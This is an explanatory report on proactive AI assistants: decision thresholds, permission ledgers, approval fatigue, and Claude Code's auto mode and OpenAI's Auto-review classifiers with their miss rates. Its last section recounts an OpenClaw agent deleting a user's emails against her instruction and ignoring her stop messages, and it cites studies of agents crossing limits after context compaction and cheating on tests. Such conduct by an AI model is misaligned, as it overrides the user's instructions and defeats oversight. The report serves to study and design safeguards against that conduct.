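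A single expiry date for everything an assistant remembers would be too crude, because people often want others to remember what they say. A friend who mentions a nut allergy wants Leah to remember it for as long as she cooks for him, but she needs the receipt for Tom's medicine only until she has collected the medicine.

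## When should an assistant stay silent, ask, suggest or act?

Suppose an assistant notices that its user's dental appointment on Friday clashes with a meeting just added to her calendar. It could say nothing, ask whether to move the appointment, or move it. If she already knows and plans to skip the meeting, asking would waste a moment of her time, and moving the appointment would mean ringing the dentist to change it back. If she hasn't noticed the clash and the assistant says nothing, she could miss the appointment.

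Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a rule for such choices in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The assistant estimates the probability p that the user wants help, calculates how good each option would be for her on average at that probability, and picks the best. This average is the option's expected utility. For acting, the formula is:

expected utility = p × (value of acting if she wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting if she doesn't)

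Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want to schedule something. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing, and if it was moderate, LookOut asked. If it was high, LookOut opened her calendar and filled in an appointment for her to check and save.

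### The thresholds in an example

The values below are invented for the dental appointment, in arbitrary units.

| Option | Value if she doesn't want help | Value if she does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | −6 | −6p |
| Ask | −1 | 4 | −1 + 5p |
| Move the appointment | −12 | 6 | −12 + 18p |

When she wants help, asking is worth a little less than moving the appointment at once, because she has to stop and answer. Silence and asking are equally good when −6p = −1 + 5p, which gives p = 1/11, or about 9 percent. Asking and acting are equally good when −1 + 5p = −12 + 18p, which gives p = 11/13, or about 85 percent. The assistant should stay silent when the probability that she wants help is below 9 percent, ask between 9 and 85 percent, and move the appointment above 85 percent. Being able to ask makes the assistant much more cautious about acting, because without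 that option it would move the appointment at anything above 50 percent.

The thresholds change with the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to help does more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. The threshold also rises when an action is hard to reverse. Suppose the dentist gives her slot to another patient immediately and has nothing else for months. Moving the appointment might then be worth −40 + 46p, and the assistant should not move it without asking unless p is at least 39/41, or about 0.95.

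The assistant could also suggest a new time by finding a free slot next week and drafting a message to the dentist, which she can send or ignore. Reading a draft takes longer than answering yes or no but saves her more work, so suppose the draft is worth −3 + 8p. With the original, reversible appointment, asking is best only up to p = 67 percent, the draft is best from there to 90 percent, and moving the appointment is best above that.

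### The value of waiting and of a question

Tang and colleagues extend this approach to agents that can do more than open a calendar. Their model has four modes: staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. Assisting means offering information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject. Acting means using tools, committing resources or changing something in the outside world. The agent chooses the mode, content and delivery together, because even a useful suggestion can do more harm than good at the wrong moment.

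Each choice earns a score made up of two benefits and four costs, all of them weighted:

score = immediate benefit to the task + long-term benefit the user endorses − interruption − burden of questions − errors and undoing them − loss of privacy

The model can also limit the total of a particular burden, such as interruptions, over time. Without a limit, an agent could interrupt someone fifty times a day, each time for a reason that looked good enough on its own.

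The table above treats silence as final. In Tang and colleagues' model, an agent that stays silent can reconsider and step in later, and the value of silence includes that option. Suppose p is 0.5, and the meeting's organiser will confirm or cancel within the hour. If he cancels, the owner needs no help, and if he confirms, she will certainly want the appointment moved. Asking now has a value of 1.5. If the assistant is allowed to move the appointment, waiting has a value of 0 if he cancels and 6 if he confirms, for an average of 3. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay itself reduces that average by less than 1.5. An assistant that only predicts whether she wants help now would miss this. Under the model, the agent should intervene only if its best available intervention has a higher value than staying silent with the option to step in later.

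A question is valuable mainly because the answer may change what the agent does next. To estimate that value, the agent works out how well it could do after each possible answer, averages the results and subtracts a penalty for the burden of asking. If it would do the same thing whatever the user said, the question gives it no useful information, although asking might still be polite. The agent can also ask a question to get permission.

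### Authorization as a hard limit

If the score treated acting without permission as just another penalty, a large enough benefit would outweigh it. Suppose the owner has never allowed her assistant to change appointments, and its designers subtract one unit from the score of any unauthorized action. At p = 0.97, moving the appointment scores 5.46, or 4.46 after the penalty, and asking scores 3.85, so the assistant would move the appointment without permission. A bigger penalty would prevent this, but a more valuable opportunity could outweigh that penalty too.

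Tang and colleagues therefore make authorization a condition that an action must meet before the agent compares scores at all. In slightly simplified notation, an action a is admissible only if:

a ∈ Perm(κ) and Pr[L(a) > H] ≤ ε

Here κ is the permission ledger, and Perm(κ) is the set of actions it allows. L(a) is the severe loss the action might cause, H is the most severe loss anyone would accept, and ε is the highest tolerable probability of exceeding it. The ledger must permit the action, and the chance of an unacceptable loss must be very small. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose an owner has authorized her assistant to pay invoices, but there is a 4 percent chance that one is a fraud that would empty her account. If ε is 1 percent, the payment is ruled out despite her permission. A completely safe action is also inadmissible if she has not permitted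 it.

Without permission, then, the assistant may not move the dental appointment, even if it is certain that she wants it moved. It can still ask, because asking for permission can be allowed when the action itself is not. At p = 0.97, asking instead of acting gives up 1.61 units of expected benefit but leaves the decision to her. If she allows drafts, preparing one reduces that loss to 0.70 units.

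An assistant can use anything it observes to estimate whether a user would be willing to have it act, but only a verified event can change its record of what she has permitted. If she says, "I wish someone would sort out my dentist", the assistant should raise its estimate, but it still may not move the appointment until she confirms that she meant this as permission. If she withdraws a permission, the assistant must stop using it even if it remains 97 percent sure that she would like the result. Tang and colleagues recommend separate levels of permission for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, contacting other people and making irreversible commitments.

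The limit is only as reliable as the interpretation of the ledger. If an entry allows the assistant to "reschedule personal appointments", it is unclear whether that covers one with a cancellation fee. If a language model decides, its interpretation of what she granted again depends on a guess about what she wanted. Narrower entries reduce this problem but lead to more requests for approval. The second condition has a similar weakness, because the agent itself estimates the probability of a severe loss, and an overconfident agent could judge a dangerous action to be safe.

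### Where would the numbers come from?

Nobody knows what number to put on the harm of an interruption. LookOut came with default values, which users could change. They could also set the two probability thresholds directly, for example at 30 percent for asking and 95 percent for acting. Most people would find that easier, though Horvitz notes that any choice of thresholds implies a set of these values.

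Whoever sets the defaults has a lot of influence over when an assistant asks. If the maker of the dental assistant sets the penalty for an unwanted question at 0.2 units instead of 1, the assistant asks when the chance that the owner wants help is as low as 2 percent, instead of 9 percent. A company that benefits when people keep returning to its product has a reason to choose the lower penalty. Tang and colleagues recommend fixing the weights before testing a system, or reporting each benefit and harm separately. They also warn against maximising engagement or acceptance, since people may accept a suggestion because it was persuasive or the default.

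The probability can be wrong too. Suppose the assistant estimates a 90 percent chance that people want help in cases where they want it only 75 percent of the time. It will move the appointment, for an expected utility of 1.5, when asking would have been worth 2.75. Its probabilities therefore need to be calibrated, meaning that people should want help in about 90 percent of the cases where it estimates 90 percent.

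### How well do assistants judge the moment?

LookOut's early users wanted more time with long messages than with short ones before accepting help with scheduling, so Horvitz made the program wait longer to offer help with long messages. Recent studies also find that people welcome help more at some moments than at others. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) gave professional programmers an assistant that volunteered suggestions about code quality during five days of their normal work. It intervened 229 times. Programmers opened 52 percent of the suggestions made just after they had committed finished work to the project's record, but only 31 percent of those made after they had rejected one of the AI's edits. They actively dismissed 62 percent of the suggestions that followed a rejected edit, which one programmer said felt "like advertisement".

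Programmers also responded to unrequested suggestions in 45 seconds on average, compared with 101 seconds for requested ones. This may be partly because the unrequested suggestions more often came as ready-made changes. All the participants came from the research panel of JetBrains, which makes the software. The number of active users fell from 18 to 8 over the five days, so the later figures may leave out people who disliked the interruptions.

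AI models tend to speak too early. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to chat online in small groups, write messages that an AI could usefully have added, and mark where each belonged in the conversation. Fifteen models then read the conversations one turn at a time and decided when to post the messages. The models chose a turn that at least one participant considered ideal only 19 percent of the time, and 46 percent of their messages came before anyone in the group would have welcomed them. When they could read the whole conversation first, they chose an ideal turn 58 percent of the time.

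The models may have been early because they rarely considered waiting. In their written reasoning, they justified posting a message solely by its relevance to the current turn in 93 percent of cases. Only about one justification in 700 considered whether a later moment might be better, which is the comparison that Tang and colleagues' model requires. The test was also hard for members of the public, who made the same live decisions and chose an ideal turn 24 percent of the time and were too early 40 percent of the time. The participants had marked the ideal turns in hindsight, and a model could not retract a message after posting it.

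Participants in small studies often rate proactive assistants highly. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant for smart glasses that offers help such as bus times and price comparisons. Of 20 participants, more than 85 percent thought its timing was appropriate, 75 percent did not find it intrusive, and 85 percent were willing to use it in daily life. But their average age was 24, and they rated help that the system generated from test data they had recorded themselves, so their answers are weak evidence of how it feels to be interrupted while crossing a road or talking to a friend. *Pro²Assist* (2026) also relies on a questionnaire given to 20 people, most of whom did not find its smart-glasses assistant intrusive.

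The way an assistant delivers help affects how welcome the help is. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers kept diaries in which they rated an assistant's timeliness at 7.9 out of 10 on average. They found its suggestions less intrusive because they appeared at the side of the screen and faded away. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes a game assistant that commented after every move. Four of the ten players complained about the interruptions, though players rarely objected to the advice itself.

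None of this research shows that proactive help leaves people better off over time. Tang and colleagues compared 13 datasets and studies in the field, and none followed the same people over a long period.

### Is asking itself an intrusion?

The thresholds assume that an unwanted question does much less harm than an unwanted action. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, found that this may not hold for harm to people's sense of competence. They asked 571 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation with an AI assistant that either helped on request, offered help and waited for an answer, or produced a draft without asking. The workers then rated how far the help threatened their sense of competence. The average was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the unrequested draft. The last two averages did not differ significantly, so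 asking first did not detectably make unrequested help less threatening. An earlier experiment with 761 workers had also found unrequested AI help more threatening than requested help, with averages of 2.70 and 2.37.

Participants reacted to imagined scenes about a single task, which was chosen because people's sense of competence depends on it. The worker could also throw away the unrequested draft, so in Tang and colleagues' terms the assistant was assisting, not acting. People might have reacted much more strongly if it had sent the presentation to the client. The experiment gives a reason to consider that asking can offend people, but it doesn't show that systems may as well act without asking.

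Participants in Yang and colleagues' study often felt unnecessarily interrupted by general questions about whether they needed help, and preferred concrete information such as an arrival time. So when an assistant has a useful and harmless fact, it may be better to show the fact unobtrusively than to ask first. Asking is easier to justify when the assistant needs permission for its next action.

People also differ in how much they mind being asked. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, built SpotMe, a browser extension that can watch the screen, listen to speech and track the mouse and keyboard. Sixteen people used it to explore public data on fatal police use of force, then chose how freely it could act in future. Seven allowed it to help directly, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted it to stay silent unless they called on it, and three said it would depend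 on the situation. One participant who allowed direct help thought answering a question each time would become "tedious and annoying", while several who chose to be asked wanted to finish their own thinking first. These choices suggest that a single default would suit many people badly, though they came after a single session on a researcher's computer and may not last.

SpotMe also let participants review moments when it had considered helping but stayed silent. Some had mistaken the silence for a delay. Once participants saw the reasons for the silence, they could disagree with them, and one wanted to tell the system not to stay silent next time. Without such a record, users can't correct an assistant that waits too often.

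### Who counts in the calculation?

Horvitz's rule measures value to the user. Tang and colleagues' score includes benefits to a shared task, but it defines long-term benefit as something the user endorses, and the user or an institution sets the limits on downsides. A designer who follows either approach could easily leave out the effects on everyone else.

Including effects on other people can change the decision. Suppose the owner's mother looks after the children during dental appointments, and a new time would leave her 8 units worse off because she would have to cancel plans. If the assistant counts that loss whenever the appointment moves, asking is worth −1 − 3p and acting is worth −20 + 18p. The assistant should then stay silent when p is up to 33 percent instead of 9, and move the appointment without asking only when p is above 90 percent instead of 85.

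Even people who share a task may want different things. In Wang and colleagues' group chats, everyone agreed on the ideal moment for only 30 percent of the messages, although 77 percent had at least one moment that everyone found acceptable. An assistant in a group could aim for those moments, but it would have to estimate several people's wishes, and it usually knows its owner's best.

Counting the mother's losses also doesn't let her refuse. In the model, a benefit to the owner can outweigh someone else's loss of privacy or convenience, but the assistant can't act without the owner's permission. To protect non-users in the same way, the ledger would have to record their permissions and refusals too, and treat them as limits.

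The model also creates a problem for bystanders because it always permits silence, and a silent agent can keep observing. Tang and colleagues separately recommend limiting sensors and memory to what the authorized service needs, but the test for admissible actions does not enforce this, so a watch that silently summarises strangers' conversations in a café would pass.

SpotMe had separate settings for what it could perceive and how much it could participate. Of the nine participants who left all its sensing on, four still restricted it to asking or staying silent, so permission to observe did not imply permission to help. One participant wanted it to filter out personal conversation if a husband came into the room. SpotMe had no such setting, and if it had, the participant would have controlled it, not the husband.

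## Should an agent be blocked by default or allowed by default?

Every set of rules for an assistant leaves something out, so its designers have to decide what happens when no rule applies. In a default-deny design, the system blocks or asks about any action that nobody has expressly permitted. In a default-act design, it acts unless a rule, a check or a person stops it.

### The case for blocking

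Tang and colleagues' permission ledger follows an old principle of computer security. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to catch. When a list of permissions leaves out something useful, people soon notice that it is blocked and fix the list. They may not notice that a list of prohibitions has let something harmful through, because everything still seems to work.

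The owner of an assistant that pays household bills could list either the companies it may pay or the companies it must not pay. If she leaves the gas supplier off the first list, she gets a reminder and adds it. The second list can't include a fraudster she has never heard of, and if the assistant pays him, she may not find out until she reads her bank statement. A list of what is forbidden is especially hard to write for an AI agent, which can come up with actions that nobody thought to forbid.

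Many prohibitions also can't be turned into rules that software enforces. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write in the instruction file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the agent's built-in controls. The controls could cover an estimated 16.6 percent of the rules, according to an automated analysis, and human reviewers' labels suggested that the true share was lower. A built-in rule can block a command, a file path or a website, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because it doesn't inspect what a file contains. The agent may still follow such an instruction, but the built-in controls won't stop it if it doesn't.

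The principle depends on refusal being safe, which is usually true of access to a file. It is less true of an agent that works while its owner sleeps. If the agent is blocked at two in the morning, its owner may miss the last seat on a flight, and an assistant that must ask before calling an ambulance may get no answer. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be easy enough that people would routinely use it correctly, but requests for approval often don't meet that standard.

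### When people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them because there are too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97 percent if that share of requests were harmless.

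Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. But the decline over a session is hard to explain without fatigue.

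A product that asks about everything can end up with no check at all for many of its users, because they switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. By June 2026, about half of its command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

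Asking a person for approval more often can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred, and concludes that the second can produce worse results because the reviewer tires. The paper modeled this fatigue and did not test human reviewers.

People do better when approval requests are few and clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those that went beyond the task. They saw plain descriptions, knew the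 day's task, and finished in about 11 minutes, whereas a real assistant would keep asking for approval for months.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects ways to keep reviewers alert, such as planting known errors to see whether they catch them, or moving people between tasks. It also recommends using reviewers who don't benefit from approval. A company could arrange that, but the owner of a personal assistant is nearly always both the reviewer and the person who benefits.

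### Designs between the two poles

In the simplest intermediate design, the agent asks the user before each consequential action and takes harmless ones without asking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a refinement in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The user confirms or refuses the action in simple cases, while in others the agent hands back control so that the user can change the details before it continues. For example, a user who likes the hotel the agent chose but needs different dates can correct the booking instead of rejecting it.

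An agent can also ask users to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. They may be reading plans more carefully, though a plan also contains more to disagree with. But a plan cannot cover what the agent discovers while carrying it out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end.

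A scoped grant is a standing permission with limits on its purpose, amount, target or duration, such as "spend up to $80 on groceries until Sunday". When a grant expires, the owner has to decide whether to renew it. In the earlier example, an expiry date would have ended the calendar sharing that outlasted a marriage. Claude Code uses a very narrow scoped grant for network access. The agent names the websites a command needs, and approval gives only that command access to them.

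Many permissions are harder to revoke. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let people change or revoke a permission later. Commercial agents generally did better, but in tests in May and June 2026, Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, did not let users withdraw its access to a folder within a session. They had to use the operating system's controls, where those existed, or uninstall the app.

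People also hesitate to commit in advance. A second group in Yan's experiment set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. They blocked only about 40 percent of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40 percent in the group without rules. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that the requests reaching them were safe, although Yan did not test this. Some participants joined the second group after random assignment ended, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

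Drafts let an assistant do nearly all the work while its owner decides whether to send the result. She sees the actual email or invoice instead of a description of it, so she can judge what she is approving. But requiring a draft limits only what leaves the system, not what the assistant reads or infers to write it.

An assistant can announce an action and carry it out after a delay unless the owner cancels. Some email services hold every outgoing message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. A delay is much riskier with an assistant that acts without being asked, because the owner may not know that the countdown has started. If the assistant announces at 1 a.m. that it will accept an invitation at 3 a.m., the owner may be asleep and unable to cancel. The countdown should start when she has seen the notice, and if she never sees it, the assistant should treat the action as unapproved.

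Reversible-only autonomy lets an agent do whatever it can undo and makes it ask before doing anything else. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests building systems that take tentative actions before approval and roll them back if the person refuses. An assistant could, for example, move old emails to a folder and return them if the owner objects. Similarly, in Claude Code's "accept edits" mode, the agent changes files in the project folder without asking and the developer reviews the changes afterwards. But the mode also lets the agent delete files there, and the developer can recover them only if a copy exists. Outside a computer, less is reversible than it seems. For example, an assistant can cancel a dinner invitation it sent by mistake, but the guests have still read it.

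### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code has moved from blocking by default to allowing by default. In August 2025, it could read files in its starting folder but had to ask before changing code or systems, according to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025). Anthropic later introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as an optional research preview for Team customers. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with some exceptions, such as organisations that use the settings for American health-privacy law.

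Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without review. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, requests to websites and the use of outside services.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent is attempting. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of the agent's tools, which may contain hostile instructions from a website or file. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching unauthorized actions. When Anthropic gave it only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for, because it didn't have their requests.

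The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model considers the action again, reasoning step by step. It checks the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for.

This last step starts from default-deny, so anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project), and the agent tried to delete a batch of them from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. The classifier also treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. This is stricter than the law of agency, under which a reasonable reading of a vague instruction can be enough to authorize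 an action.

A user can lift many blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but she has to name the detail that makes the action dangerous. Permission to overwrite a branch's history does not count unless she says which branch. An approval normally covers one action. A restriction such as "wait until I review before deploying" holds until she withdraws it, and the agent can't decide for itself that she has finished reviewing.

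Auto mode keeps no separate record of these restrictions, though. The classifier rereads the conversation each time, and a restriction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a formal rule for any restriction that must hold. Tang and colleagues' ledger would avoid this problem because it stores permissions apart from the conversation.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

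Anthropic has published error rates for an early version of the system. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, the full review wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere, it missed 5.7 percent. The quick filter alone would have missed 6.6 percent of the 52 real cases, but it would have blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

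In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says it found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good. The hardest part was therefore judging implied permission, which people also find difficult.

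### Why Anthropic changed the default

The main argument for the change is that auto mode blocks more dangerous commands than people do when a product asks them to approve everything. In the tester experiment, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Auto mode also did not get worse as sessions grew longer.

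Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Another model rated the harm in each session and judged whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are of little use for estimating how often harm occurs in general.

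The company also has a commercial reason for the change. Auto mode lets the agent work for hours without stopping, and business customers who adopted it completed about 25 percent more pull requests, though this may be because keener users adopted it first.

The data provide good evidence that auto mode is safer than clicking through requests, and stronger evidence that it is safer than no checks at all. They provide much less evidence about how it compares with reading each request. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

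### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI built Auto-review for the same purpose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent approval requests were driving users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to switch off the restrictions, write rules that were too broad, or approve things they did not understand. The check on OpenAI's dots is also called Auto-review.

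Codex's design relies more heavily on a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer in which Codex can work freely. When Codex tries to act outside it, a separate agent called Auto-review considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effects, then allows or refuses the request. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and Auto-review examined the other 720. It refused 7, and Codex found a safer alternative for 4 and asked the user about the other 3.

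Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved, and refused 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which the agent had been overeager. It missed 9.7 percent of those cases, while auto mode missed 17 percent of real ones. This doesn't show that auto-review is better, because real overreach may be harder to recognise than examples written for a test.

### Two defaults in one product

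A product can set different defaults for different tools. Anthropic does this in its service for companies that build their own agents. According to its *Permission policies*, built-in tools run automatically by default, while tools on external servers wait for approval. Whoever runs an external server can add new tools at any time, so the approval step is meant to keep a company's agent from using a tool that nobody at the company has considered.

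This applies the fail-safe principle to third-party software. It sorts tools by where they come from, which is only a rough guide to what they can do. The built-in tools include the command line, which can delete files, while an external tool may only look up the weather. Companies can change the setting for each tool, or choose a third option in which Anthropic's server allows each use, refuses it or refers it to a person.

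### Can a system learn what people would permit?

An assistant that could learn to predict its owner's answers could ask her less often and still follow her preferences. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked about 200 Americans what data an imagined assistant could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. They then trained a system to predict each person's choices from their earlier answers and those of similar people.

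The system that Wu and colleagues tested predicted people's answers correctly 85.1 percent of the time, but it also predicted permission for 15.2 percent of the requests that people had refused. When it made only its most confident predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but these covered about a quarter of the requests, so the owner would have to answer the rest. The test included only answers of "always share" or "never share." It left out "yes, but ask me next time" and "no, but ask me next time," which people may choose when they are unsure, so the real task is probably harder.

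People's past answers also don't always reflect what they want. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78 percent of the time, and a system that learns from those answers will repeat the mistake. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since the person may just be tired of being asked. They also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. For example, someone who stops an assistant from calling a restaurant may object to the time of the call or to the assistant making calls at all.

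It is therefore safer to use such predictions to decide when an assistant should ask or prepare a draft, as in Tang and colleagues' model, than to treat them as permission.

### Whom the checks protect

Auto mode and Auto-review both check whether the user wanted an action and whether it is too dangerous. Some of auto mode's rules also protect other people. For example, it blocks the agent from disrupting colleagues' work on shared machines, and from sending sensitive details to someone unless the user has authorized sharing them with that recipient. But the user can authorize sharing details of a colleague's illness without the colleague's consent.

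The checks also focus on what an agent changes or sends. Claude Code can read most files without review, which makes sense for a developer's own project. The equivalent for an agent in a watch would be unrestricted listening.

It is also unclear whether results from coding apply to homes and personal affairs. Anthropic says its published data cover only Claude Code, but in October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and Team plans. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their work, and their agents act through written commands that another model can inspect. Restoring an earlier version can't undo a message sent to a former partner, and whether the message is harmful may depend on a history the classifier has never seen.

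Yan's experiment is closer to everyday life. In a third group, a model reviewed each action and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. It correctly referred all seven overreaching actions, but participants then approved 46 percent of them. Even with accurate referrals, the decision still depended on a person's attention.

A coding session normally begins with a request, and the classifier can compare each action with it. When an assistant chooses its own task, there may be no request to use for comparison. If the classifier then treats everything the agent chose as unauthorized, it will block nearly all proactive help, but if it checks only for danger, it will allow any task that seems harmless, whether or not the owner wanted it.

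## How do agents come to exceed the permission they were given?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest emails to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The agent began deleting emails anyway. She sent it several messages from her phone over about three minutes, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting emails. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and shut it down there.

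Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same routine had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue blamed the difference on compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the software running the model compacts the older text into a summary and continues from that. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she concluded that the summary had left out her instruction to wait.

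Her explanation is plausible but incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence that the agent had remembered, because her question had just reminded it. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Her messages contained other words, so they may not have triggered it.

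An agent can exceed its permission by losing an instruction, interpreting a vague one too broadly, treating access as permission, or stretching one approval to cover similar cases. It can also do so without making a mistake, when a product update expands what it collects or does.

### Instructions that get lost

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Yue's explanation by re-creating her request in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted user told it to continue, without approving any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37 percent). It did so in only 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived (8 percent). In one session, the summary also described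 the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction seems to explain much of the problem, but an agent can also disregard an instruction it has just received.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of summarizing a conversation from the effect of omitting the limits stated in it. Agents crossed a limit in 87 percent of runs when the summary omitted the limits, but in none when the summary kept them or when the agents had the full conversation.

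Summaries lose some kinds of instruction much more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions that people had given coding agents in 44 real sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2 percent of instructions about what to build, but 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone and 35.9 percent of those about how to work. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but a limit such as "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

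The losses add up because each summary draws on the one before. Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming test with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the software's instructions were to keep any constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. But the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the missing rules did not cause the cheating.

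A separate record of the user's limits preserves them much better than an ordinary summary does. Wang and colleagues tested a tool that extracts these limits from the conversation and attaches them to each summary. The tool preserved more than 90 percent of the limits, while the ordinary summaries in their study kept 17 percent on average.

### Vague instructions

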